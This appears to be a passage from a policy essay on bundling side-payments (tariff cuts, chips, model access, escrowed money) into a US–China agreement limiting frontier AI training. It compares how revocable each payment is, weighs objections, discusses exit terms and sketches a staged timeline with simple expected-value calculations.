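Most other governments would give up the option to build large data centers later, and they would also face costs now. MIRI notes that monitoring is expensive relative to the economies of small countries, which often have little intelligence infrastructure. Technical help, money and access to supervised computing power could compensate these governments. The United States and China would be the natural funders, and under the draft they would already fund the agreement's regular budget as the first members of its Executive Council.

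These payments are cheap, but they create dependence. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that plans around promised benefits can end up more vulnerable than before if the provider withdraws them. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* argues more broadly that American-led sharing could further concentrate power in the United States and China while doing little for poorer countries' own abilities. A government worried about this might prefer money or electricity infrastructure, which it would keep if the agreement ended. It might also ask for a vote on the rules, which the draft does not offer.

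### Comparing the payments

| Payment | Can the payer stage it? | Can the payer withdraw it? | Could it undermine an AI limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions relief | Yes, one sanction at a time | Yes, quickly | Indirectly, by funding secret work |
| Territorial recognition | Hardly, since it is one decision | Yes in law, at a high political cost | Yes, if it concerns Taiwan |
| Security guarantees | Partly, from arms sales to a treaty | Yes, but the ally may then want its own advanced AI | Yes, if a guarantee protects a cheat |
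| Trade access | Yes, by product and tariff | Yes, within months | Indirectly, by paying for chips |
| AI chips | Yes, by shipment | Future shipments only, unless chips need a renewable license | Directly |
| Access to models | Yes, by model and amount of use | Almost at once, if the provider runs the model | Somewhat, by helping with AI research |

Access to models that run on the provider's own computers looks like the best AI incentive to offer. The provider can watch how people use a model, slow it down or offer an older version. It can also offer a narrow system, such as one for medical diagnosis, that is of little help in building a more powerful AI. Sending the model's weights abroad would remove all these safeguards.

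A provider can cut off access to a model in minutes, and Justen notes that a benefit needs more credibility if the provider can easily revoke it. A state would therefore be unwise to close its own laboratories in return for access alone. It would also want something it could keep, such as money or infrastructure, while the revocable access preserved the provider's leverage.

Chips could become easier to withdraw. Aarne and Petrie describe licenses that expire unless approved parties sign an update, and Belfield describes chips that slow down or stop without regular approval. The recipient would then have to trust whoever controlled these approvals. Aarne and Petrie warn that a party could refuse to sign in order to extract concessions, and they consider letting some of the other parties extend the old license.

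Withholding new chips may also give less leverage than Belfield assumes. Belfield argues that states cannot usefully stockpile chips because companies need each new generation to compete at the frontier. But a pause would end much of that competition, so old chips would stay useful for longer. Better training methods would make those chips more dangerous.

### Objections to bundling

Rewarding restraint gives governments a reason to develop capabilities they can later agree to limit. Justen warns that states might speed up their AI programs to gain bargaining power. Israel's suspended annexation plan raised a similar problem, since the UAE normalized relations in return for Israel withdrawing a threat it had itself created.

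A partial remedy is to base payments on the chips and laboratories a country had on a date before the talks began, so that later construction earns nothing. Payments could also shrink for countries that join late. Bahrain joined a month after the UAE and got much less. But neither rule would work well against a state the agreement cannot do without. If the Netherlands held out for more, the other parties would probably pay, because no one else makes the lithography machines.

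Bundles can also harm outsiders, as the 2020 bargain harmed the Sahrawis. The more issues a bundle includes, the more easily two powerful governments can trade away something that belongs to somebody else. The parties could rule out any concession that would mainly harm people not represented in the talks. This would exclude a bargain over Taiwan's status but still allow the parties to trade concessions on trade, money and access to technology. The rule would make agreement harder, since territorial claims are among the things governments value most, but it would help keep Taiwan's cooperation.

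A third worry is that a quarrel over one issue will spread to the others. American and Chinese officials have kept talking about AI despite quarrels over chip controls, partly because the two issues aren't formally linked. Under a bundle, a dispute over tariffs could release China from a limit on AI training.

The parties could reduce this danger by making each response proportionate. If a tariff cut came late, China could delay a concession of similar value, but only a serious and lasting breach would release it from the training limit. The restored UN sanctions on Iran showed the weakness of relying on a single, severe penalty. However, proportionate responses would protect China less, because it would have to keep its limit in place for a while after Washington stopped providing the promised benefits. China would want something in return for bearing that risk.

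The last objection is that no realistic payment could match the value of leading in AI. But the payment only has to cover the difference between what a state expects from racing and what it gets if it and its rivals all stop. With Aarne and Petrie's example values, that difference is 0.08 for a leader with an 80% chance of winning. The objection does hold for a government that values victory at 3 or 5, and some leaders may think that way. They would not join in exchange for rare earths or lower tariffs, but only if they came to see the race as more dangerous or their own victory as less certain.

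### Making the promises last

In the earlier bargains, benefits that continued by default lasted better than benefits that needed new decisions. Congress could therefore approve tariff cuts that would continue for a fixed period unless inspectors reported a breach, so a president who did nothing would leave them in place. Cash could go into escrow, as Sudan's compensation did, and be released to a country as inspectors confirmed each step. China has no independent legislature that could hold its leaders to a promise, so other governments would have to rely more on what they could observe and on what China stood to lose.

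A statute would also bring the incentives before Congress, where some members may support a limit on AI but oppose what is offered in exchange, as some supported the Abraham Accords but opposed the sale of F-35s to the UAE.

Public opinion could produce the same split. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers public support for limits plausible in the United States and Britain, but notes that data from most countries are sparse. In a YouGov poll from January 2025, 60% of Britons favored outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans. That autumn, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults, and 64% said that superhuman AI should not be built until it is proven safe, or should never be built. Campaigners for limits paid for both polls, and opinion may have changed since.

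Neither result is much evidence of support for the rest of a bundle. A voter can favor a ban on superhuman AI and still object to Chinese inspectors or to tariff cuts for China. In Morocco and Sudan, people wanted the American concessions but disliked recognizing Israel. An AI agreement may have the opposite problem, with a popular main commitment and unpopular side-payments. Governments would then do better to choose side-payments that could also benefit their own voters, such as a steady supply of rare earths.

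Exit terms affect the value of every payment. Finke examined earlier treaties on arms and the environment and found that none set specific criteria for ending the treaty because it had achieved its goal. Their exit terms mostly deal with states that want to leave early. The Paris climate agreement, for example, requires a year's notice. The United States has left it, rejoined, and given notice again.

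Finke recommends that an AI agreement last five years. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering the dangers of uncontrolled AI, misuse and social upheaval. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far, which took about four months. It would give members time to respond if an outsider began to catch up. If there were no such outsider, Finke would include no right to withdraw.

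The draft by Scher and colleagues has stricter exit terms, under which a departing state loses its large clusters. These terms protect the remaining members better, but they would make joining much riskier for a state that doubts it will be paid. Finke's terms are easier to accept, and their fixed duration gives negotiators a natural length for the side-payments. However, developers who expect the limit to lapse could spend the fifth year preparing to race, just as the payments are running out. Holding back a large final payment until the parties had agreed on what came next would give them some reason to renew.

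### A staged bundle and where it could fail

Scher and colleagues also propose reaching their agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. A bundle could follow the same order and attach a benefit to each step. The dates below are illustrative.

| Time | AI commitment | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | The United States and China declare their large clusters | Neither adds controls on chips or rare earths |
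| Month 6 | Inspectors check the declarations, and supplier states track new chips | First tariff cuts; purchase guarantees for suppliers |
| Month 12 | The training limit takes effect for all members at once | Further tariff cuts; computing time and money for countries with little AI |
| Year 5 | Members agree on new conditions, extend the limit or end it | Final payment after they decide |

The first concessions require only that both governments refrain from something, so they could begin without new money. The expensive ones come after inspectors have confirmed a step, which avoids giving a party its full reward at the start, as happened with Morocco. Concessions to China would also avoid areas that make secret training easier. The United States would get its main benefit, Chinese restraint, as soon as it accepted the limit itself.

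The bundle could fail before the limit takes effect. In the first year, inspectors would learn where each country's chips are, and neither government could take that knowledge back if the other walked away. Either might therefore declare only its commercial clusters and hide its military ones. Starting with a few sites would reduce the damage from a collapse but make it easier to hide others.

The delay would also make the limit less effective if training methods keep improving threefold a year. By month 12, a run at the permitted size would achieve what took three times as much computation at signing. The parties could lower the limit, but they would have to negotiate the reduction before signing, because a later demand for one would look like the condition that Trump added to the Saudi nuclear agreement.

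Congress could refuse the tariff cuts at month 6, or a new administration could tighten chip controls for reasons unrelated to the agreement. Proportionate responses might contain either dispute, but they would help little in a crisis over Taiwan, when both governments would be thinking about war and the suppliers' factories would be at risk.

The entry condition also has to hold at month 12, when the limit begins to bind. Suppose the leader puts its chance of winning at 70% when it signs. It expects 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.945 from racing, so it signs without needing any payment. If one of its companies then makes a breakthrough that raises the chance to 80%, racing is worth 1.08. The leader will then do better to walk away at month 12 unless the remaining payments are worth more than 0.08 to it.
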